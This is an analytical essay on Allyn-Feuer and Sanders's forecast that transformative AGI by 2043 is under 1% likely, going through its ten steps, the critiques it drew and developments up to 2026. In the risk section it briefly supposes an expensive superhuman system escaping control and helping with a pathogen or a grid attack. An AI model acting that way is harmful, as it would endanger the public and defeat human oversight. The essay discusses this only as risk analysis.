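# Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's argument that transformative AGI by 2043 is under 1% likely

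## The contest question, the authors and their calculation

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is a forecasting paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. They forecast something more demanding, transformative AGI, which they define as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and that is in use on a large scale. They split its arrival into ten events that must all happen by 2043, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

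### The contest

The paper was an entry in the AI Worldviews Contest. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened the contest in March 2023 to look for arguments that might change the beliefs behind its spending on AI. Entrants chose between two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043. The second was how likely humanity is, if AGI arrives by 2070, to suffer an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a loss about as permanent) because it loses control of an AGI system. The six prizes totalled $225,000. An anonymous panel of the funder's own staff judged the essays. Two thirds of an essay's mark depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the other third on how well it clarified the concepts involved.

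Open Philanthropy also disclosed that the panel's members had beforehand put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 0.4% is about 25 times smaller than the lowest estimate and more than 100 times smaller than the highest, so even the most sceptical judge would have had to lower their estimate a great deal to agree with them.

The essay was not among the six winners, chosen from 135 submissions, that Jason Schukraft listed in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Scepticism about timing does not seem to have ruled it out, since one of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in advanced AI within thirty years. Judging by the titles, theirs was the only winning essay about when advanced AI would arrive.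 The funder also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

The loss is only weak evidence against the entry's argument. Schukraft gave no reasons for passing over particular entries, and conceded that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The entry's length probably hurt its chances too, since the rules warned that judges would find it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words and it runs to more than 75 pages.

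### The authors and their records

Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics from the University of Michigan, where he used machine learning to model how the genome relates to the workings of cells and organisms. By 2023 he had spent five years in GSK's AI department, rising from engineer to director of AI product. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford, where he studied technologies that might overcome the limits of today's silicon transistors. He then advised semiconductor companies as a management consultant before joining OpenAI as a research engineer. He said that nothing in the paper reflects OpenAI's beliefs or private information. Their knowledge of biology and chips is relevant to the forecast, which relies on a comparison between computers and brains.

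Both men offered their forecasting records as a reason to give the paper a second look before dismissing it. Allyn-Feuer's record consists of public predictions that went against prevailing opinion. On January 24, 2020, he wrote that the new coronavirus in Wuhan had a significant chance of becoming a pandemic and killing tens of millions of people. That June, he judged it most likely that COVID-19 vaccines would prove highly effective and roll out at scale before the end of the year. In 2013 he had doubted the engineering of the Hyperloop, a proposal to move passengers through vacuum tubes, and in 2016 he had doubted carmakers' promises of highly automated cars by 2021. He compiled the list himself and grants that some of his other predictions turned out less well.

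Sanders has tournament rankings, which are better evidence because someone else kept score. He came 15th of roughly 10,000 in SciCast, a tournament on science and technology, and first of about 1,000 in a 2014 competition to forecast US economic output. He also won about $4,200 in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, apparently the one that later earned the Forecasting Research Institute its $75,000. Sanders remembered the SciCast questions as running for months or a few years and covering such things as the efficiency of a new kind of solar cell or whether Amazon would offer drone delivery by a certain date. These results suggest that he can tell a 3% event from a 30% one, but they don't test twenty-year forecasts assembled from ten parts, and Sanders himself told readers not to put much weight on them.

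Neither author appears to have revised the estimate in public since, and Allyn-Feuer seems to have made no further public statement about AI timelines. The paper includes a second calculation for 2100, which gives 41%. In the online discussion that followed publication, Sanders guessed perhaps 3% by 2053, though he said he had made the guess "without much thought". He pictured the probability as an S-shaped curve, nearly flat for the first twenty years and steeper afterwards, because ten more years would allow time to build chip factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks.

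### What would count as transformative AGI

Open Philanthropy kept the contest's definition deliberately loose, asking about "something like" AI that can be trained affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean less than $25 per hour of equivalent human labour, or about $50,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. That sum has to cover computing, training and any robot body the job needs. They also require enough of these systems to be at work to do most of what people now do for pay, so a laboratory demonstration would not count.

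Many major advances in AI would not count as transformative AGI under this definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name two: superhuman AGI that is too expensive, and cheap AGI that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Other examples follow from their list of steps. An AI that did all the world's desk work for a dollar an hour would not qualify if nobody could build affordable hands for it. An AI that met every skill and price requirement would also fall short if there were too few chips to run it widely. Sanders said in the discussion that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities to AI as smart as humans, or to AI that more than doubled the output of the world economy, so neither of those is enough by itself. He also said he would not count an AI manager that hires people to do the physical work, because everyone would still have to go to work.

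This is a fair reading of the contest's wording, though less clearly of its purpose. In a footnote to the definition, Open Philanthropy explained that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, so it welcomed essays based on related ideas such as human-level AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept to the main definition, which matters a good deal when they draw conclusions about risk.

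### Multiplying the ten steps

Their method depends on conditional probability, the probability of one event given that certain others have happened. Suppose a college admits half of its applicants by an entrance exam, and 60% of those admitted pass the final exam. The chance that a random applicant passes both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The second number must be the pass rate among admitted students, who are better students than the average applicant. If only 40% of all applicants would pass the final, using that rate would give 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which is too low.

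The same rule extends to any number of events:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₁₀) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₁₀ given A₁ to A₉)

This is a theorem of probability, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, applies to a world already on course for transformative AGI, where investors have strong reasons to build factories at an unprecedented pace. Without that assumption, their figure would be much lower. The assumption can also lower an estimate, since they think war and restrictive regulation are more likely in a world close to transformative AGI than in an ordinary one.

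The last five steps concern what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call derailment, in which regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemic or depression pushes transformative AGI past 2043. For each row, the right-hand column below gives the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
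| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
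| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The final product, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the joint odds, is 0.3996% before rounding. Most of the fall happens in the early steps. Ruling out all five derailments raises the result to only about 1.1%. Keeping all the original estimates except the 16%, and raising that one to 100%, gives 2.5%.

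None of the ten probabilities looks outlandish, and seven are at 60% or above. Ten equal probabilities would have to be about 58% each to give the same 0.4% product, 79% each to give 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, and 92% each to give 45%. The large gap between Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% and the judges' 45% therefore comes down to whether a typical step is slightly more likely than not or nearly certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a total above 10% requires unreasonably high probabilities. They also admit that any scheme with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", which leaves them open to the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster makes an event look improbable merely by dividing it into enough steps.

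### From the forecast to the risk

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that if transformative AGI is this unlikely, the basic problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and of existential risk from AI will not be pressing within the next twenty years. This conclusion depends on their decision at the start of the paper to set aside one-off catastrophes in which the cost of the AI is irrelevant.

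The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2043 has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and transformative AGI) + P(catastrophe without transformative AGI)

If the forecast is right, the first part cannot be more than 0.4%, but the forecast does not limit the second. For example, a government might run a single superhuman system at $10,000 an hour, in one data centre and with no robots. By the paper's standard this would not be transformative AGI, because it fails on price, robots and scale. If the system escaped control and helped someone make a pathogen, or broke into the networks that run a country's power supply, the harm would not depend on its hourly cost.

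Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own numbers give a rough probability for such systems. Leaving out the steps on running costs, robots and mass production gives about 9%, and leaving out the step on learning speed as well gives 23%. These figures are crude, because the authors estimated the later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and because someone could invent the algorithms without finding anyone to pay for an extremely expensive machine. Still, Sanders agreed in the discussion that the odds of AGI by 2043 are "much, much higher" than the odds of the transformative kind. The contest's judges put the chance of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, at about 5% to 50%. Applying that range to the 9%, purely as an illustration, gives a risk of roughly 0.5% to 4.5%, compared with at most 0.2% from transformative AGI.

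Some disasters would require AI that is cheap and widespread. For example, people might gradually hand over the economy, and then the government, to machines they can no longer do without. A low probability of transformative AGI is reassuring about such dangers, at least until 2043. A system that exists in only a few expensive copies also has fewer resources and is easier to switch off. But the authors would need a separate argument that expensive or uneven AI cannot do irreversible harm, and their ten steps do not include one.

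A late date also does not make a problem less pressing if the solution takes decades to find. Given a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, someone who expects alignment research to take thirty years might well want it to start now. Sanders himself does not seem complacent. In the same discussion he called AI safety an important and neglected problem, and said that creating entities with the potential to be more powerful than humanity was "a scary, scary thing".

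## Algorithms, learning speed and robots

Three of the ten steps concern what AI systems and robots will be able to do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probabilities at 60% for algorithms, 40% for learning speed and 60% for robots, which multiply to 14.4%. A reader who considered all three steps certain, but accepted the other seven estimates, would raise the final figure from 0.4% to about 2.8%.

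### Four tasks as evidence about algorithms

Sanders explained in the online discussion that the first 60% is the chance that by 2043 researchers will have algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. He thought higher forecasts "completely reasonable" but struggled to justify anything near 100%.

Much of the case for doubt in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* comes from four tasks on which progress had been slow: walking, simulating a worm with 302 neurons, driving a car, and radiology. Each is a far smaller job than transformative AGI, so if engineers can spend decades on one of them, twenty years looks short for nearly all the tasks people do. Biologists published a map of the worm's neural connections in 1986, but in 2023 nobody could yet simulate the animal faithfully.

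Experts have also badly misjudged the pace of AI progress in driving and radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Sanders argued that AI scientists have a long record of such overconfidence, though he granted that sceptics have been overconfident too.

One could object that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders picked tasks on which AI progressed slowly and left out those on which it progressed quickly, such as Go. The definition of transformative AGI partly justifies this choice, since an AI that can do nearly everything must also do the hard things. A more serious problem is that engineers worked on these tasks separately, often with methods made for one task. Their slow progress is weaker evidence about a general method that could learn many tasks at once.

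Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised a different doubt in a long comment on the paper. He thinks computing power and algorithms largely substitute for each other, and guessed that the machine learning of 2013 could do more or less anything the methods of 2023 could, given far more computing power and some fiddling. On this view, a program that drives badly may simply lack computing power. The two sides therefore disagreed about the algorithms as well as the supply of chips. Another participant put an 80% chance on the methods of 2023 producing AGI if someone could supply 10⁵⁰ arithmetic operations, a physically impossible amount. Sanders put the chance of this working at the first attempt at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent.

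Christiano also accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of counting the trouble with self-driving cars several times. They treat it as evidence that the algorithms are missing and that learning from the real world is slow, while also holding that human-level performance needs far more computing power than a car carries. Any one of these would explain the delay. If a car drives badly because nobody has the right algorithms, we can't tell from its failures whether the right algorithms would also learn slowly. This objection seems correct, and it weakens driving as evidence for the second step in particular.

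### What has happened to the four tasks

Driving has changed the most since 2023, when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could write that self-driving cars had had no impact on taxi jobs. By September 1, 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, was running a commercial driverless service in 13 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). State data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week. The cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, which affects the cost of the service but not how well the cars drive. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than its benchmark for human drivers.

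Waymo may also be affecting jobs. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported that the data firm Gridwise found ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing does not prove that Waymo is the cause.

Driverless taxis were still delayed. In 2017, Christiano's middle estimate was that the public would be able to hail one in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. The true number was one at most, and he admitted to losing a bet on the subject. Waymo reached that range roughly three years late, which looks like a fairly small error for an AGI forecast with a twenty-year horizon.

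Sanders said in advance which self-driving results would change his mind. If robotaxis were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere, he would keep his view. If they could quickly learn new signs and rules, and so spread rapidly across all countries, he would make a "strong positive update on AGI". In 2023 he doubted that a Waymo car would cope well even in a new city. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that in October 2026 Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory within a week. That expansion was quick, but it was all within the United States, in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. So far, the results are closer to the case in which Sanders would keep his view than to the one in which he would change it.

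Radiologists are still in demand, but employment is a poor measure of how well algorithms read images. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record number of places in 2025, nine years after Hinton's advice. Software could equal radiologists at reading images without putting any of them out of work, because they also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and cheaper readings may lead hospitals to order more scans.

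Researchers have made a little progress on simulating the worm. In 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a model of its nervous system, body and surroundings that reproduced its zigzag movement towards food, with detailed models of 136 of its 302 neurons. This task was always the least relevant of the four. A map of the wiring does not give the strength of each connection, and no learning algorithm can supply those missing measurements. Language models have also advanced without anyone simulating an animal.

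Humanoid robots could walk and run by April 2025, though not reliably. That month, 21 of them started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished. The winner took about 2 hours 40 minutes and needed three battery changes.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

If someone has already built AGI, the probability of the first step should be at or near 100%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the press account that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived".

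Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have not agreed on a test. Musser similarly complains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of AGI, once a technical term, has drifted. The specialists in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) rejected OpenAI's description.

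Some of the evidence from mathematics is impressive. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Within days of the launch, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form that a computer could check. Astra scores lower on other tests, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 59.3% on a set of agent tasks called Agents' Last Exam.

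Reliability is another weakness. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026), reported that Astra could work alone for 12 hours at 50% reliability but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The article also treats the disagreement over AGI as proof that it has not arrived. That is a bad argument, because people can disagree about a vague word no matter what machines can do.

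This step of the forecast concerns whether present algorithms can learn nearly any valuable task. The results in mathematics make 60% look low for desk work, and a forecaster starting today could reasonably choose a considerably higher probability for it. Those results are much weaker evidence about cooking, nursing or plumbing. Even a justified claim of AGI would settle only this step of the forecast.

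### Learning faster than people

An algorithm that can learn any task may still take too long to learn it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that people take 20 to 30 years to become skilled adults, and that much of this learning is sequential, meaning each attempt depends on the result of the one before. A chef learning to make soufflés bakes one, sees what went wrong and adjusts the next. The chef could bake a thousand at once with a thousand ovens, but would get only one chance to correct mistakes from that batch. If an AGI built in 2035 had to learn this way for 20 to 30 years, it would be ready between 2055 and 2065.

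The authors therefore think that transformative AGI by 2043 needs "non-sequential reinforcement learning training methods with no real human analogue". Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the system receives a score for its actions. They considered three ways round the problem:

- Simulation lets a system practise at computer speed. It works only as well as the simulation matches the world.
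- Recorded data lets a system study what others have done. The recordings do not show what would have followed from a different action of its own.
- Parallel practice lets many copies try a task together and pool their results. It saves time if one round of many attempts can replace many rounds of one.

Christiano did not see why learning time should be an obstacle. People can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, he argued, and the forecast covers twenty. They can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours because they reuse skills they already have, and AI systems should be able to do the same. Developers can also run tens of thousands of copies at once. He thought it extremely likely that 10,000 copies would cut the time at least tenfold, which would reduce 20 to 30 years to two or three.

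He based his other estimate on existing reinforcement learning, which seemed to him to need roughly 10,000 sequential rounds, each with a huge number of parallel attempts. If every attempt takes an hour, training would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. He added that most physical tasks give useful feedback within an hour, so many would take less time.

Sanders agreed with nearly all of this and said that learning time would be no barrier if AGI already existed. But if AGI came in 2038, he reckoned, only about four years would remain to train it for nearly every human job. He also thought that the need for real-world feedback would limit how fast even a large number of copies could learn. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, could teach itself Go quickly because a computer can represent the board exactly and work out who has won with very little computation. Driving is harder to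 learn because simulated streets differ from real ones, collisions are expensive, and companies have to pay for fleets and human supervisors.

As a further example, he said he could not picture a program becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children, although it might master other skills first and transfer them safely. He added that companies very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever or well read, because dealing with customers, suppliers and staff takes years of practice. In a small test of this kind of work since then, an AI system ran a shop in San Francisco. Huxiu reported that it fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without judgement and lost $62,000 in four months.

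The feedback argument is good for work like this, where results arrive late and mistakes hurt people. It is less persuasive for cooking, since ten thousand robot kitchens could each bake a soufflé a different way, and the results could inform a second round the same afternoon. Christiano argued that training would probably take less than two years with human-level learning, which the earlier step assumes. He attributed the trouble with self-driving cars to a lack of algorithms that learn anything like people do.

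The two steps also overlap. Sanders defined success at the first as algorithms that learn in a realistic amount of time. If AGI needed decades of schooling for each job, it would arguably fail that test already, yet the 40% for the second step discounts for slow learning again. The second step still has some force if it covers only the narrower risk that AGI arrives late and then needs five or ten years of training. That would justify some discount, but 40% is a heavy one. Sanders said he was "pretty open to updating higher" on this step, and that Allyn-Feuer was more pessimistic.

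He had also said that the step would be much easier if early AGIs could learn from very few examples. GPT-6 Astra offers some evidence that they may. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The environments are computer games, so the result doesn't account for the time that real-world practice takes, but needing fewer attempts would also reduce the waiting when a robot practises in a kitchen.

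A model may not retain what it learns in this way. Huxiu noted that Astra invents its own notation to solve a problem and then discards it, so nothing builds up across tasks. A human apprentice remembers what they learned on earlier tasks. Developers can include a model's experience in later training, so this limits the current product more than AI in general.

### Robots

Robots get 60%, and the calculation behind the step is simple. Suppose a robot works for 20,000 hours before it wears out and its body may add $10 to the cost of each hour. The most it can cost is then

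20,000 hours × $10 per hour = $200,000

That leaves $15 of the $25 hourly limit for computing and everything else. If the world wants 800 billion hours of robot work a year, the number of robots that wear out each year, and that factories must replace, is

800 billion hours ÷ 20,000 hours = 40 million robots

Factories would have to build 40 million robots a year however many hours each robot works annually. At 2,000 hours a year, a robot lasts ten years and the world needs 400 million at any time. At 8,000 hours a year, it lasts two and a half years and the world needs 100 million. If robots lasted 40,000 working hours instead of 20,000, factories would have to build only 20 million a year, and each robot could cost $400,000.

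Forty million robots is less than half the number of motor vehicles the world makes each year, so industry could build that many. They would cost up to $8 trillion a year. The target may also be too low, because 800 billion hours is the full-time work of only 400 million people, and more than three billion people have jobs.

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. To reach 40 million in 2043, output would have to grow by about 56% a year for 18 years, which few industries have managed. But robots need not look like people. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, and 40 million is about 74 times that number.

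Price is a smaller obstacle than making a robot good enough to do the work for thousands of hours. In 2024 Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, was already selling a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall from $16,000, less than a tenth of the $200,000 allowance.

How good a robot body has to be depends on the AI controlling it, as Christiano pointed out. Very powerful AI might manage with existing bodies, whereas weaker AI would need better ones. Sanders replied that existing bodies could not do most human jobs even if human-level AGI controlled them. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent senses. As evidence, he noted that remote-controlled robots are rare, even though plenty of intelligent people would be happy to operate one for a dollar an hour.

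This is clever evidence because a human operator supplies the intelligence, so only the machine is being tested. It isn't conclusive, since a remote operator sees a delayed picture and has little sense of touch, and an onboard AI need not have either problem. Still, if robot bodies were the easy part, more businesses would probably have tried remote operation.

If readers think transformative AGI does not need robots, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tell them to enter 100% for this step. Doing so raises the overall probability only from 0.4% to 0.67%.

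## The cost and supply of computing power

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign 16% to the step on running costs and 46% to the step on the supply of chips and power, which multiply to about 7%. Treating both steps as certain while keeping the other eight estimates would raise the final figure from 0.4% to 5.4%. Both steps depend on how much computing an AGI would need, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start with the human brain, the only thing known to be able to do every human job.

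### How much the brain computes

Engineers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where one operation is a single sum such as an addition or a multiplication. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, made a simple estimate for the brain. It has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each carries a signal about once a second, and she counted one operation per signal:

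10¹⁵ synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 operation = 10¹⁵ FLOPS

Cotra estimated that a brain computes at about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, though in several calculations she used 10¹⁶ to leave a margin. One H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in practice, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found it astonishing that a brain might do no more than that. They multiplied Cotra's figures by 1,000 because neurons are complicated, and by another 100 because neurons compute more often than they fire, which gave 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS.

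The factor of 1,000 comes from research on a single neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict how a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the brain's cortex, would respond to incoming signals. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers. The researchers' institute, ELSC, puts the network's size at 600 to 900 artificial neurons in its *In the Spotlight*, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rounded this to about 1,000. The cell was a detailed computer simulation, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described the data as coming from real cells in a dish.

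Sanders acknowledged in the online discussion that a smaller network might do the same job. That same month, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) published one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. It matched the same simulated cell with 53,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and a second version did so with 8,000, compared with about 10 million in the original network. The new design keeps a set of slowly fading memories of past signals, which seems to suit what a neuron does.

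Parameter counts allow a rough comparison, although parameters are not operations. If each parameter requires two operations every millisecond and the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, the original network implies about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS for a whole brain, and the smallest new one about 2 × 10¹⁸. Some other evidence favours a higher figure. The original research used a rat cell, and according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, human pyramidal cells are harder for such networks to copy than rat ones.

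The argument for the factor of 100 is weaker. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that it has to compute whether to fire, even when it doesn't. They compare Cotra's method to estimating the size of a computer file by counting only the 1s. But Cotra counted signals passing through synapses, so a neuron that receives thousands of signals without firing still adds to her total. Sanders later acknowledged that the maximum firing rate may overstate the information a neuron carries, perhaps tenfold.

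Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had made a much more thorough estimate after consulting more than 30 experts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) separately allowed between 100 and a million FLOPS per neuron for determining whether it fires. His preferred method still gave only 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS for the whole brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and less than 10% likely that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹. He noted that the pyramidal-cell research could imply about 10²¹. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gives Carlsmith's range as 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ and places its own estimate near the top. This is accurate but omits how unlikely he thought the top of the range was.

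Carlsmith also distinguished between how much computing power would be enough and how much is necessary, since a better design than the brain's might need far less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AGI could need much less computing power than a brain, or much more, and their calculation allows for both.

### The gap between $250,000 and $25

In May 2023 the cheapest H100 they could find cost $4.76 an hour to rent. They assumed that a very large buyer might pay $2.50. At that price, 10²⁰ FLOPS would take

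10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips, at a cost of 100,000 × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour

A machine doing 10²¹ FLOPS would cost $2.5 million an hour. Costs would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to bring that down to $25.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect better chips to provide at most a fraction of the cost reduction that transformative AGI would need. Computing per dollar improved about 27% a year between Nvidia's A100 chip and its successor, the H100. Fifteen more years at that pace would multiply computing per dollar by about 38 and leave five years to build the hardware. They think the pace is more likely to slow than to speed up, because transistors are no longer getting much cheaper. They give a replacement for the silicon transistor about a 0.3% chance of arriving in time.

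Electricity is an even harder problem. An H100 and its cooling use about ten cents of electricity an hour, so a 10²¹ FLOPS machine with a million of these chips would cost $100,000 an hour to run even if the chips were free. A hundred million such machines would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are therefore nearly certain that, if AGI becomes cheap by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computing power than their estimate for the brain.

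Prices since then fit their view of hardware fairly well. By the end of 2025, several cloud companies were renting H100s for $2 to $3 an hour. Nvidia's next major chip, the B200, does about 2.3 times as many operations per second at the same numerical precision, but it costs more to rent, so the gain per dollar is smaller. The B200's advantage is larger when a model can run at lower precision, as many trained models can.

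### Where the 16% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine two sets of guesses to get the 16%. The first covers how much computing power a human-level AGI needs. They give a 10% probability to each of ten levels, from 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less to 10²⁵ or more. The second covers how much more computing power a dollar will buy than in 2023. They give 2% to no improvement, 50% to a 10-fold improvement, 40% to 100-fold, 6% to 1,000-fold and 2% to 10,000-fold or more.

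In 2023 a dollar an hour paid for 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS, so

hourly cost = FLOPS needed ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × hardware gain)

For example, an AGI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOPS would cost $2.50 an hour on hardware 100 times better. The combinations that come in below $25 are these:

| Computing needed | Hardware gain that brings the cost below $25 | Chance of that gain | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less | 10 times or more | 98% | 9.8% |
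| 10¹⁷ FLOPS | 100 times or more | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOPS | 1,000 times or more | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ FLOPS | 10,000 times or more | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ FLOPS and above (six levels) | none of those considered | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | 15.6% |

The paper prices four more combinations, such as 10¹⁷ FLOPS with a tenfold gain, at about $30 an hour and counts them as failures. By the formula above, they cost exactly $25 an hour. Their combined probability is 9.8%, so counting them as successes would raise the total to about 25%. This second sum is not in the paper, though it uses only the paper's numbers. Each level spans about a tenfold range, so some AGIs in these borderline combinations would cost well under $25 and others well over. But the $25 also has to cover training and any robot body, which is a good reason to count these combinations as failures.

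The choice of levels matters more than the borderline cases. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only 10% to the lowest level, which contains both Cotra's estimate and Carlsmith's best guess. They still call their guesses "extremely optimistic" compared with Cotra's and Carlsmith's, because they allow for an AGI that needs a thousandth of a brain's computing power. That is true only if one accepts their figure of 10²⁰ for the brain, since a thousandth of that is 10¹⁷, which is 100 times Cotra's basic estimate for a whole brain. In their favour, Carlsmith was assuming the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create, and the first AGIs could use computing power inefficiently.

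Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which he thought would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The table shows the same increase, because each tenfold reduction makes one more level attainable. Lowering the estimate by five orders of magnitude, to match Cotra's, would raise the probability of this step to about 66% and the whole forecast to about 1.6%.

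### What existing AI suggests

Christiano was most sceptical of the paper's brain estimate. He argued that if the estimate were a good guide, copying the visual cortex would take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks.

Carlsmith estimated that a network that classifies images about as accurately as people do needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPS to keep up with a person. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so its share of 10²⁰ FLOPS would be at least 10¹⁸, or 100 million times as much. Carlsmith warned that the comparison is not quite fair, because the visual cortex does far more than name objects and the networks make mistakes that people would not. For the 10²⁰ figure to be right, those differences would still have to account for a factor of 100 million.

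The same problem arises with driving. Christiano supposed that driving might use a tenth of the brain, and estimated that the computers in self-driving cars run at about 10¹⁴ FLOPS. A tenth of 10²⁰ FLOPS is 10¹⁹, which would take 10,000 H100s. Waymo's cars drive themselves with far less computing power than that.

Sanders replied that Christiano had attributed to him and Allyn-Feuer several beliefs they did not hold. They did not think that AI would struggle to do much better than brains, that an AGI would have to simulate neurons precisely, or that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, should behave like a brain of about 1,000 neurons. Christiano conceded that the GPT-3 comparison was unfair. But Sanders accepted as a fair summary that they expected AGI to need around a million FLOPS for each synapse in a human brain, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

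Allyn-Feuer and Sanders clarified that they don't think AGI has to imitate neurons, but this leaves their estimate of the computing power it needs with less support. Christiano asked why the computing power needed to imitate a neuron should then determine the middle of their range, and he never got a full answer. The range is wide, which helps because it gives some probability to AGI that needs very little computing power. But six of its ten levels are at 10²⁰ FLOPS or higher, and the successes in vision and driving are evidence against giving those levels so much probability.

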